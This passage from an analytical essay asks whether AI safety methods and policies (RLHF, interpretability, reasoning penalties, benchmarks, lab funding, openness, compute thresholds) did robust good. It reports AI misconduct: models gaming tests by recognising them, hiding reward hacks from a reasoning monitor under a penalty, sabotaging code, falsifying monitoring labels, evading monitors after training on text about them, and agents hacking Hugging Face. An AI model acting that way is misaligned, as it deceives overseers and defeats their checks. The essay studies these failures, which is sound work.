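where *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 51 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, the result is

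51 / (1 + 50 × 0.3) = 51 / 16 ≈ 3.2.

If 30% of the variation in each expert's error comes from something they all share, such as an influential essay that was wrong, and 70% comes from their own mistakes, then 51 experts carry about as much information as three independent ones. Averaging their answers removes nearly all of the individual error but none of the shared error. Doubling the sample to 102 would raise the effective number of independent experts from 3.19 to only 3.26, and no sample could raise it above 3.33. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits mathematically and called them "remarkably low".

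The 0.3 is an assumption, as nobody seems to have measured the figure for AI governance specialists. At 0.1, the 51 experts would be equivalent to 8.5 independent ones, and at 0.5, to about two. The formula strictly applies only to averages of numerical estimates from equally skilled people, so it is a rough guide to a survey in which people tick "somewhat agree".

The correlation may not have been small. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Three days before the survey closed, Schuett and colleagues held an online workshop for the people they had invited, and 21 of them came to discuss how to create best practices. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that people who see one another's predictions make more similar ones, which can make the group less accurate. Some of the 21 may have filled in the survey beforehand, and the answers were anonymous,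 which should have reduced the pressure to agree with colleagues. More broadly, AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* listed insularity and too little independent thought among their own movement's mistakes.

People who never speak to each other can also make the same errors, because they often rely on the same information. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes this in its review of research on group decisions, and adds that a majority can be trusted only if each person is right more often than chance. If 51 people independently judge whether a policy would help or harm, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 24% of the time, and one expert picked at random would be a better guide. Muehlhauser changed his mind within a year about whether chip subsidies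 would do good or harm, and specialists have no long record of tested judgements about AI policy to show whether they are right more than half the time.

The minister might know how reliable each expert is, but not how much their errors overlap. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) asked which strategy guarantees the best result whatever the overlap. When there are two possible states of the world (the law helps or it harms) and two choices (pass it or don't), the best strategy is to follow a single source and ignore the rest. This maximin reasoning is very cautious, and in more complicated decisions the best strategy does combine several sources. A minister needn't dismiss the other experts, but without some idea of the overlap, 50 endorsements guarantee little more than one.

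### Why vague statements win

Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, but considered this "a feature, not a bug", because others could settle the details of popular practices later. Experts may disagree about those details. Suppose that, of 100 experts, 30 would support only a two-week outside audit, 40 only a two-month audit, and 28 only an audit of at least six months, while two oppose audits altogether. The statement "labs should commission audits" would win 98% support, but no specific audit rule would win a majority. In practice, support would usually fall less than this, since many people who want a six-month audit would accept a two-month one.

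Several of the survey's statements also leave key terms undefined. Two examples are that labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions and that they should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. An executive who thinks no foreseeable model will be that dangerous can agree to the pause, and so can a campaigner who thinks the latest model already is. Safety restrictions in general scored 1.8 on the scale from −2 to 2, but specific restrictions scored lower. Releasing a model in stages scored 1.3, and offering it only through the company's own servers scored 1.2, even though the statement was only that labs should "strongly consider" the latter.

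Vague wording doesn't always increase agreement, though. The statement that labs should register large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" scored only 1.1, and Schuett and colleagues speculate that respondents weren't sure which government body that would be. People may like vague wording when they can interpret it themselves but distrust it when a government will decide what it means. Naming details also has a drawback, since a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to a statement that gave two technical risk-management standards as examples.

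### Supporting a practice is different from predicting its effects

People can agree that labs should do something because it seems responsible, or because they think a decent company would do it anyway, and Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons. The first Unjournal reviewer wondered whether respondents would still support audits that significantly delayed product releases (quoted at more length in Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*).

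Delay matters because competitors react to it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit holds up each release by three months. If every leading lab commissions audits, the risk of a disaster falls by 2 percentage points. If only the most careful lab does, a less careful rival overtakes it and the risk rises by 1 point. If the chance that the others follow is *q*, the expected reduction in risk is

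2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1,

which is positive only if *q* is above one third. The survey's statement on audits said that "AGI labs" should commission them, so respondents may well have pictured all the labs acting together. Someone who did that could strongly agree with audits while believing that a single lab's audits, or a single country's audit law, would make things worse.

Workshop participants raised this problem. They said that labs might give up profit for safety only if their rivals did the same, and that each lab could tell itself a less responsible company would get ahead if it held back. They also mentioned legal liability. A company that carefully records the risks it finds may be creating evidence for later lawsuits against it, so a rule requiring risk assessments could lead its lawyers to keep the assessments short.

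Even a good forecast of the net effect would not show that a measure is robust, because each expert forecasts for the future they expect. Agreement therefore tests a measure only across the futures that the group's members expect. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described an expert discussion whose participants differed widely about when AGI would arrive. If everyone in such a group backed a measure, that would be some evidence that it is robust to different arrival dates, but much weaker evidence that it is robust to an abusive government if nobody in the group expected one.

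### What agreement is still good for

Expert agreement is still useful evidence, and three independent experts provide much more of it than one. Suppose each is right 70% of the time about whether a policy helps, and a minister starts out thinking that help and harm are equally likely. If all three favour the policy, the odds that it helps rise to about 13 to 1, or 93%. That is enough to act on if the policy is cheap or easy to reverse.

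Agreement also has practical value apart from what it says about the policy's merits. A law with supporters in companies, universities and campaign groups is more likely to survive a change of government, and a modest law that lasts ten years may do more good than a better one that the next government repeals. (The same durability is a drawback if the law turns out to be harmful.)

Publicising the agreement can also make a measure work better. In the audit example, suppose each lab initially sees a 25% chance that the others will follow. One lab's audits then raise the risk by a quarter of a point on average. If the survey persuades everyone that the staff of rival labs want audits too, and the chance rises to 50%, the same audits reduce the risk by half a point on average. The survey might have this effect even if its respondents had no special knowledge of the effects of audits. Schuett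 and colleagues had a similar hope. They wanted to help turn individual companies' experiments into common practice, and eventually into standards and law.

### When opponents agree

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who usually disagree, because they are less likely to share the same errors. By the formula, adding one outsider whose errors are unrelated to those of the 51 experts would raise their effective number from 3.2 to 4.2, more than any number of additional insiders could. But this requires giving the outsider's opinion about a quarter of the total weight, whereas a simple average would give it 1/52.

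The November 2025 Asterisk essay is the best example in AI policy. Its two camps are real opponents. The AI Futures Project had written a long reply rejecting six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. When the joint essay came out, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed it had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

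The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find so few. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote a first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. They agreed on fairly specific proposals, such as having independent auditors examine AI systems during training as well as at the end, and giving legal protection to outside researchers who test them. Their agreement on these proposals is better evidence than a high score for "audits", because people with opposite expectations had to accept the same wording.

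Experts who support the same action don't always do so for the same reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents all want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to have ways of controlling it that don't depend on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls will help manage AI's effects. Their opponents agree about weaker systems but expect the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A government could therefore cite both camps to support funding research on control, but not to support relying on such controls.

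The method also favoured agreement. The participants were looking for common ground, so they left out proposals that divided them. Because they wrote the essay together, their answers were less independent than separate replies to a questionnaire would be. Their forecasts also overlapped for the next few years, the period their proposals mostly concern. The two camps share some assumptions that other people reject. For example, both think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, which a trade union might dispute.

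RAND has looked for agreement at a higher level. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way to coexist with it in which humans keep "meaningful agency", and a global security system stable enough to let people build that arrangement. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, highlighted the paper's claim that America and China both want to avoid futures in which they lose the capacity for self-determination.

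That common interest seems real, and it gives the two governments a reason to talk. But the agreement is about ends, and vague wording is again a problem, now on a larger scale. An American official may believe that export controls on chips protect America's self-determination, while a Chinese official believes they threaten China's. Yuan also states in the introduction that the views in the translation belong only to the original authors, so the translation isn't evidence that Chinese experts, let alone their government, endorse the RAND plan.

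### What a better survey would ask

Reinstein, who helped manage the Unjournal evaluations, later called for a follow-up survey with more careful sampling and sharper questions. One question might read: "Suppose that from 2028 American law requires an outside audit of up to three months before the release of any model above a stated size. Compared with current law, how likely is this to reduce the chance of an AI disaster by 2040, and how likely to increase it?" This wording specifies the action, its extent, the date and the baseline. Respondents would answer once assuming China adopts a similar rule and again assuming it doesn't, then explain in a sentence or two how they think companies would respond.

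The researchers could invite half the sample from outside AI safety. They could also collect everybody's answers before any workshop and repeat the questions afterwards to see how much of the agreement came from the discussion. To test how much wording matters, they could give half the respondents a vague version of each measure and the other half a precise one.

Surveys should also report how many respondents expect a measure to do good in every scenario, because averages can hide this. Suppose that in each of three scenarios, 80% of respondents expect an audit law to help. The share who expect it to help in all three is 80% if the same 20% disagree each time, but only 40% if a different 20% disagree each time. Such a survey would take far longer than 15 seconds per statement, so it could cover perhaps five measures instead of 50.

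## Technical safety methods once thought clearly good

AI safety researchers have recommended technical methods for long enough that we can check some of their early judgements. Four methods looked like clear improvements: training models on human feedback, studying their internal workings, penalising bad conduct in their written reasoning, and scoring them on safety benchmarks. All four later drew criticism, but some criticisms weaken the claim that a method was robustly good far more than others do.

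Suppose a city gives every household a free smoke alarm. A wrong-sign criticism would be that the scheme does harm, because people now trust the alarm and leave pans unattended, so more of them die in fires. Critics could also say that the scheme does too little, because most of the city's fire deaths happen in factories; that the city carried it out badly, because the installers forgot the batteries; or that it displaced something better, because sprinklers would have saved more lives for the same money.

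Only the wrong-sign criticism means that the city would have been better off without the alarms, so only that criticism refutes a claim that they were robustly good. But the other criticisms can become wrong-sign criticisms. An alarm that does too little becomes harmful if the mayor closes a fire station because of it. And if the council had already ordered sprinklers and cancelled them to pay for the alarms, the baseline includes the sprinklers, so the alarms leave the city worse off.

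### Training on human feedback

A programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg has to express that goal as a score computed from the robot's sensor data, and the robot may earn a high score without doing what the programmer wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this problem to the concern that powerful AI will pursue objectives that conflict with human values. They wrote that being able to communicate to AI systems what people actually want would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

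In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the reward model gives two behaviours scores of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. The researchers adjust the model until its predictions fit people's choices as well as possible, then train the system to earn high scores from it. Because the reward model scores most of the system's behaviour, people had to judge less than 1% of it. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

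OpenAI later applied the method to language models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. In tasks such as summarising a text, the trained models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues called the method "a promising direction for aligning language models with human intent".

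Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also had obvious commercial value. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from soon after InstructGPT's release, predicted that the work would be a big deal and that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested". ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Some people in AI safety then argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that safety researchers had therefore supplied what was missing from a product that started a race between Google and Microsoft. One critic estimated the extra investment in AI at around $10 billion.

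Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended the method in 2023 as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge who couldn't settle the question alone. Researchers can also learn more about how a basic solution fails by building it than by speculating.

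Christiano thought the critics had exaggerated the commercial effect. He argued that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use, and built on a much better model than GPT-3. In his view, training it on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and companies would soon have adopted human feedback anyway. He guessed that several years of work on the method and on early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

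If companies would have adopted human feedback anyway, safety researchers caused little of either the AI race or the improvement in how chatbots behave, and only made both happen somewhat earlier.

The dispute eventually came down to how much human feedback had sped up advanced AI. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback. If human feedback caused half of the speed-up, its share was at most two weeks on Christiano's estimate and four to eight on the critic's. If its safety benefits were worth three extra weeks of preparation, it then did net good on Christiano's estimate and net harm on the critic's. Neither could measure the true figure, so the criticism that human feedback did more harm than good remains unresolved.

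There is better evidence that human feedback does too little. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has since published case studies from the summer of 2026 in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. Human feedback didn't prevent these failures, but companies train their models in many ways, so we can't tell what it contributed to them.

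More training can still fix many problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each problem, also worked on larger models, and beat the methods that 28 experienced human researchers devised in up to eight hours. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that public tests can already measure. Human feedback is weakest where people can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, and these experiments don't address that difficulty.

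Some safety researchers also thought that work on human feedback had displaced better work. Companies needed the method for their products, so safety specialists could have left it to them and studied the failures it wouldn't fix. The complaint is reasonable, since the field was small, though Christiano would answer that the harder work depended on having the basic method first.

### Studying a model's internal workings

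A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. Anthropic's *Research* page describes this work as "a foundation for AI safety". If people could read a model's plans directly, they wouldn't have to take its answers on trust. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team historically focused mainly on a long-term agenda aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models".

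Google DeepMind's team had similar ambitions and gave them up. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team reports that it had been disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hoped that each pattern would stand for one recognisable idea, such as a city or a lie.

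The team measured its progress by how closely the rewritten lists matched the originals. The match improved, but nobody knew how close it had to be to be useful. When the researchers finally tried practical tasks, the results were mixed. They had expected detectors built from these patterns to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders did help the team discover things about a model they hadn't thought to look for. The team concluded that the technique was worth having but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it.

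The DeepMind team's main regret is that it didn't test the technique on practical tasks from the beginning, which it thinks would have helped it learn much faster. It also says that the technique did too little and displaced better work. These criticisms don't mean that the research did harm, and the team explicitly declined to call the more ambitious work useless.

A much simpler technique soon proved useful. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team compared the model's internal state on a pair of contrasting prompts, took the difference as a rough marker of "this is a test", and subtracted it while the tests ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial,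 and altering a model's internal state can have side effects, but 8% was clearly a better estimate than zero.

Interpretability has since become part of pre-release checks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in ordinary words and a second copy to rebuild the state from the description alone, which works only if the description carries real information. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

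By December 2026, Anthropic's team had also changed its priorities. Lindsey writes that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of bad behaviour, such as when Claude directed cyberattacks at real people and systems. The team also continues some basic research on how models think.

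One argument that interpretability research could do more harm than good is that understanding a model could help people make it more powerful. An engineer who finds out why a model makes mistakes in long calculations can try to fix it. But for years the field struggled to produce anything of practical use, so it is unlikely to have sped up AI by much. The worry becomes more serious as the methods improve, because a company that can trace the cause of bad behaviour will have a more reliable product to sell. Interpretability could also give false reassurance, as any safety test can, because an audit covers only a small part of what goes on inside a model.

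### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

A current model usually writes out its reasoning before answering a hard question. Developers read this text, often with the help of another AI, to catch plans to misbehave. Sometimes they find a plan to cheat, such as editing a test so that a broken program passes. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model earns its reward without doing the task.

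Penalising a model for writing bad plans seems an obvious improvement, since the reasons for giving bad answers low scores seem to apply to bad plans too. It extends the approach that Ouyang and colleagues called promising, in which a model learns from people's judgements of what it writes.

In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any model that Google released. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning as training went on, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

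These figures are worse together than separately. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that number rose by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions. The shortcuts it didn't mention would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would fall only from 888 to about 801. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have reported that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

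The reason is that a model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest attempt scores 6 points on average, a shortcut scores 10, and the penalty for mentioning the shortcut is 5. An open shortcut then scores 5, less than honest work, but a silent one still scores 10. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so it favours hiding the shortcut, even if the model doesn't understand that anyone is watching. Without the penalty, open and silent shortcuts both score 10, so training doesn't favour hiding them.

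Google also did a similar run in which the grading process could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The penalty therefore probably caused the silence about hacks, but this is only one small run, and a penalty that reliably detected shortcuts in the solutions might work differently.

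Of the four methods, this one faces the clearest criticism that it does more harm than good. The penalty made cheating harder to detect without making it rarer, so developers lost a warning sign. This criticism applies only to punishing what the reasoning says. Reading the reasoning remains useful, as long as developers don't train away whatever they find.

Even without penalties, written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how models think. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for this didn't exist yet.

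Publishing safety research may cause a related problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a 2026 research roundup, describes a finding that models trained on text about how monitors or benchmarks work evade those monitors and score as safer on those benchmarks. Developers train models partly on public writing, so a company that explains its monitoring in detail could help the next model avoid it. This weakens the case that transparency is good in every future, though a company could publish its results and keep the details of its monitors private.

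### Safety benchmarks that measured general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored test questions. Safety benchmarks were supposed to show researchers whether AI was becoming safer as well as more capable. For example, Ouyang and colleagues cited results on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, as evidence that human feedback had made their models more truthful. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was intended to help people learn to get reliable information from AI that knows more than they do.

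In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores measured anything separate from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models an ability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the ability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

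| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
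| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ordinary ability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the first five rows look like tests of ability too. A company could train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also found that the more capable models flattered users more, so developers can't expect models to behave better just because they are more capable.

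Knowing what is right is different from doing it, which may explain some of the pattern. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a wrong, and a model could pass while still behaving badly. MACHIAVELLI measures what a model does when bad behaviour helps it win. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such neat distinctions. They list arguments for and against working on several areas of safety research, including truthfulness and bias, and they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be separate from general ability. This is a good reason to distrust any technical method supported only by a plausible argument.

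A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful. Ouyang and colleagues compared models with the same basic design before and after training on human feedback, and the models trained on feedback gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often, a difference that size can't explain. People misread the scores when they compare a large new model with a small old one and credit the improvement to safety work. This is therefore mostly a criticism of execution. It is also partly one of displacement, since researchers who aimed at these scores may have put their effort into general ability by mistake. It becomes a wrong-sign criticism if a company or regulator approves a dangerous model because of a high score.

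Newer tests measure particular kinds of misconduct. Chen and colleagues used public benchmarks such as MASK, which tests for deception, and HarmBench, which tests whether users can trick a model into helping with something harmful. They then checked their improvements on a benchmark not used in training and in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They measured general ability separately, so that a model couldn't look safer just by becoming more capable, or by becoming too weak to do harm.

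A model may behave well on these tests because it recognises them, a problem Ren and colleagues didn't measure. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% would have looked excellent on any leaderboard. The 2026 research roundup reports that developers get more accurate measurements by replaying real conversations with users or simulating the conditions in which people will use the model. Such tests are harder to recognise because they look like ordinary work, but developers will have to keep renewing them because models are getting better at noticing the difference.

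## Policies and institutions once thought clearly good

Judgements about policies and institutions depend more on argument, because nobody can repeat the years since 2017 without OpenAI in the way that Google could repeat its training run with the reasoning hidden from the grader. The four criticisms from the smoke-alarm example still apply: an action may do more harm than good, have too little effect, be carried out badly, or displace something better. All four appear in the debates about backing a careful AI company, publishing research openly, basing legal thresholds on computing power, and restricting chip exports.

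### Backing a careful company

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young non-profit. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought the few leading AI research organisations would largely determine whether safety research had good working conditions and was respected, and would influence what governments heard if transformative AI seemed close.

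Open Philanthropy's reasoning was partly about robustness. It found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would prepare it for a wider variety of situations than funding any single line of research. It also predicted that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years. The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

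*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from just after the grant, argued that OpenAI and DeepMind were probably doing little work on problems highly relevant to superintelligence. If so, they drew money and attention away from groups that did study the problem, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by presenting their own work as a route to safe superintelligence. The essay's main assumption now looks wrong, because OpenAI's research turned out to matter a great deal. Critics still argue, however, that OpenAI set off a race.

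The grant money probably did little to cause that race, since the full $30 million was 3% of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Such a small sum can't earn much credit either, so the case for the grant rests on the board seat. Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021. In 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Board members there evidently had less power than their formal position suggested.

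By then Amodei and several colleagues had left to found Anthropic, and the case for backing a careful developer became a case for backing the new company. The premise was that the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them, and *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes it as sincere. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left in late summer 2026, partly from doubt that the company's existence had made the world better.

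Whether the premise holds depends on two quantities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe is 5 percentage points less likely if the careful company leads than if a careless one does. Founding the careful company gives it a 30% chance of leading, but the extra competition adds 1 point of risk whoever leads. The net reduction in risk is

0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 points.

If the careful company is only 2 points safer than its rivals, the result is 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4, and the world would have been safer without it.

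Zarkesh thinks the race effect is large and the difference between companies is smaller than Anthropic's staff believe. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and by giving Chinese developers a stronger model whose outputs they could train on (distillation). Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research to make AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions, which The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) also mentions.

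The letter's most useful point is that Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because the more charitably they regard their competitors, the harder it is to justify their own company's speed. In the example, this bias would lead them to overestimate the 5. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for steps such as bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. A careless company would be unlikely to do all that, so the difference between companies isn't zero either.

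Other people left at about the same time. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, in a statement that Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because each would lose too much by falling behind. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Benton, who was about to join the evaluator METR, thinks Anthropic had avoided an equally bad incident partly through luck. The commercial pressure was strong. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and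 that OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to leave. In his letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he rejects each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally, arguing that none of them is ready to build it safely. He compares this claim with his own past belief that catastrophic risks were remote, which he held because it allowed him to continue his work.

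Anthropic's founders chose in 2021 whether to create the company, but in 2026 it will exist whether or not one more safety researcher works there, so an employee could accept all of Zarkesh's criticism and still think that staying does good. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a decision to join, moving from studying AI risk at a funder to helping design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Bengio's best reply is that safety researchers could work elsewhere. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design, has more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and needs staff. Bengio has an interest in recruiting them, but they can now leave Anthropic without giving up technical work.

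Some critics with inside knowledge make a serious case that backing a careful AI laboratory did more harm than good. The question remains unresolved because nobody knows how fast OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies would have moved without Anthropic.

### Open publication

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. The promise looked safe because publication is normal in science, lets outsiders find mistakes, and makes it harder for one company to keep a powerful technology to itself.

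When Open Philanthropy made its grant, it wrote that distributing AI broadly might reduce the risks, but that "the opposite may also turn out to be true" if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI was already changing its mind by 2018, when it wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. A year later, it released GPT-2 only partially. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to favour openness. Safety and competition are hard to separate as reasons for secrecy, because withholding details to prevent misuse also keeps them from rivals.

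Specialists had moved the same way by 2023, when nearly all those surveyed for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* favoured internal review before publication. But 13.7% disagreed that labs shouldn't release powerful models openly unless they could show that doing so was sufficiently safe, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey.

Dean Ball made the case for openness to Wiblin in September 2025. He worries about a future AI company worth $50 trillion, and thinks people could better resist such a company if many of them had capable systems of their own. He compares the danger to South Korea, where companies owned by a few families account for much of the economy. This concern about power was his original reason for defending open models, although in public he talked more about innovation because it was easier to persuade people with that argument. He added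 that perhaps open source "is actually terrible", and that nobody knows enough yet.

Opponents answer that a release can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers if someone finds a dangerous use, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Ball accepts that some malicious people will get through. The proposed defense is several imperfect layers, such as inexpensive precautions by developers, intelligence work, screening of DNA orders and surveillance for outbreaks, because a government that tried to stop every misuse of open models would have to intrude heavily on private life. Each side argues that the other's policy does more harm than good, since openness may help criminals and secrecy may give a few companies lasting power. Which danger is greater could depend on the model.

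Companies can also be open about their progress without giving away their models. OpenAI recently published the perplexity losses of its models, which measure how well they predict text. A model with an average loss of 2.0 per word is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 7.4 (e^2.0) equally likely ones, and a loss of 1.9 lowers that to 6.7. Zarkesh says that laboratories guard these figures closely and calls their release "a true olive branch", because companies could use them to agree on a slower pace of development. Publishing them could also serve OpenAI's interests, since a limit based on perplexity may suit it better than its competitors. Other researchers can't build a model from a list of its losses, so most of the criticism that drove OpenAI's retreat doesn't apply to this kind of openness.

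### Legal thresholds based on training compute

A law for the most advanced AI has to say which models it covers. Before training a model, developers don't know exactly what it will be able to do, but they know roughly how much computation they will use. Legislators can therefore set a computation threshold and exempt models below it. Muehlhauser suggested such a threshold in his 2023 policy ideas for Open Philanthropy, as a simple way to define frontier models.

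The usual American figure is 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 of them would need

10²⁶ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds,

or about 96 days. No student project could cross that line by accident. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to decide which companies had to report to the government.

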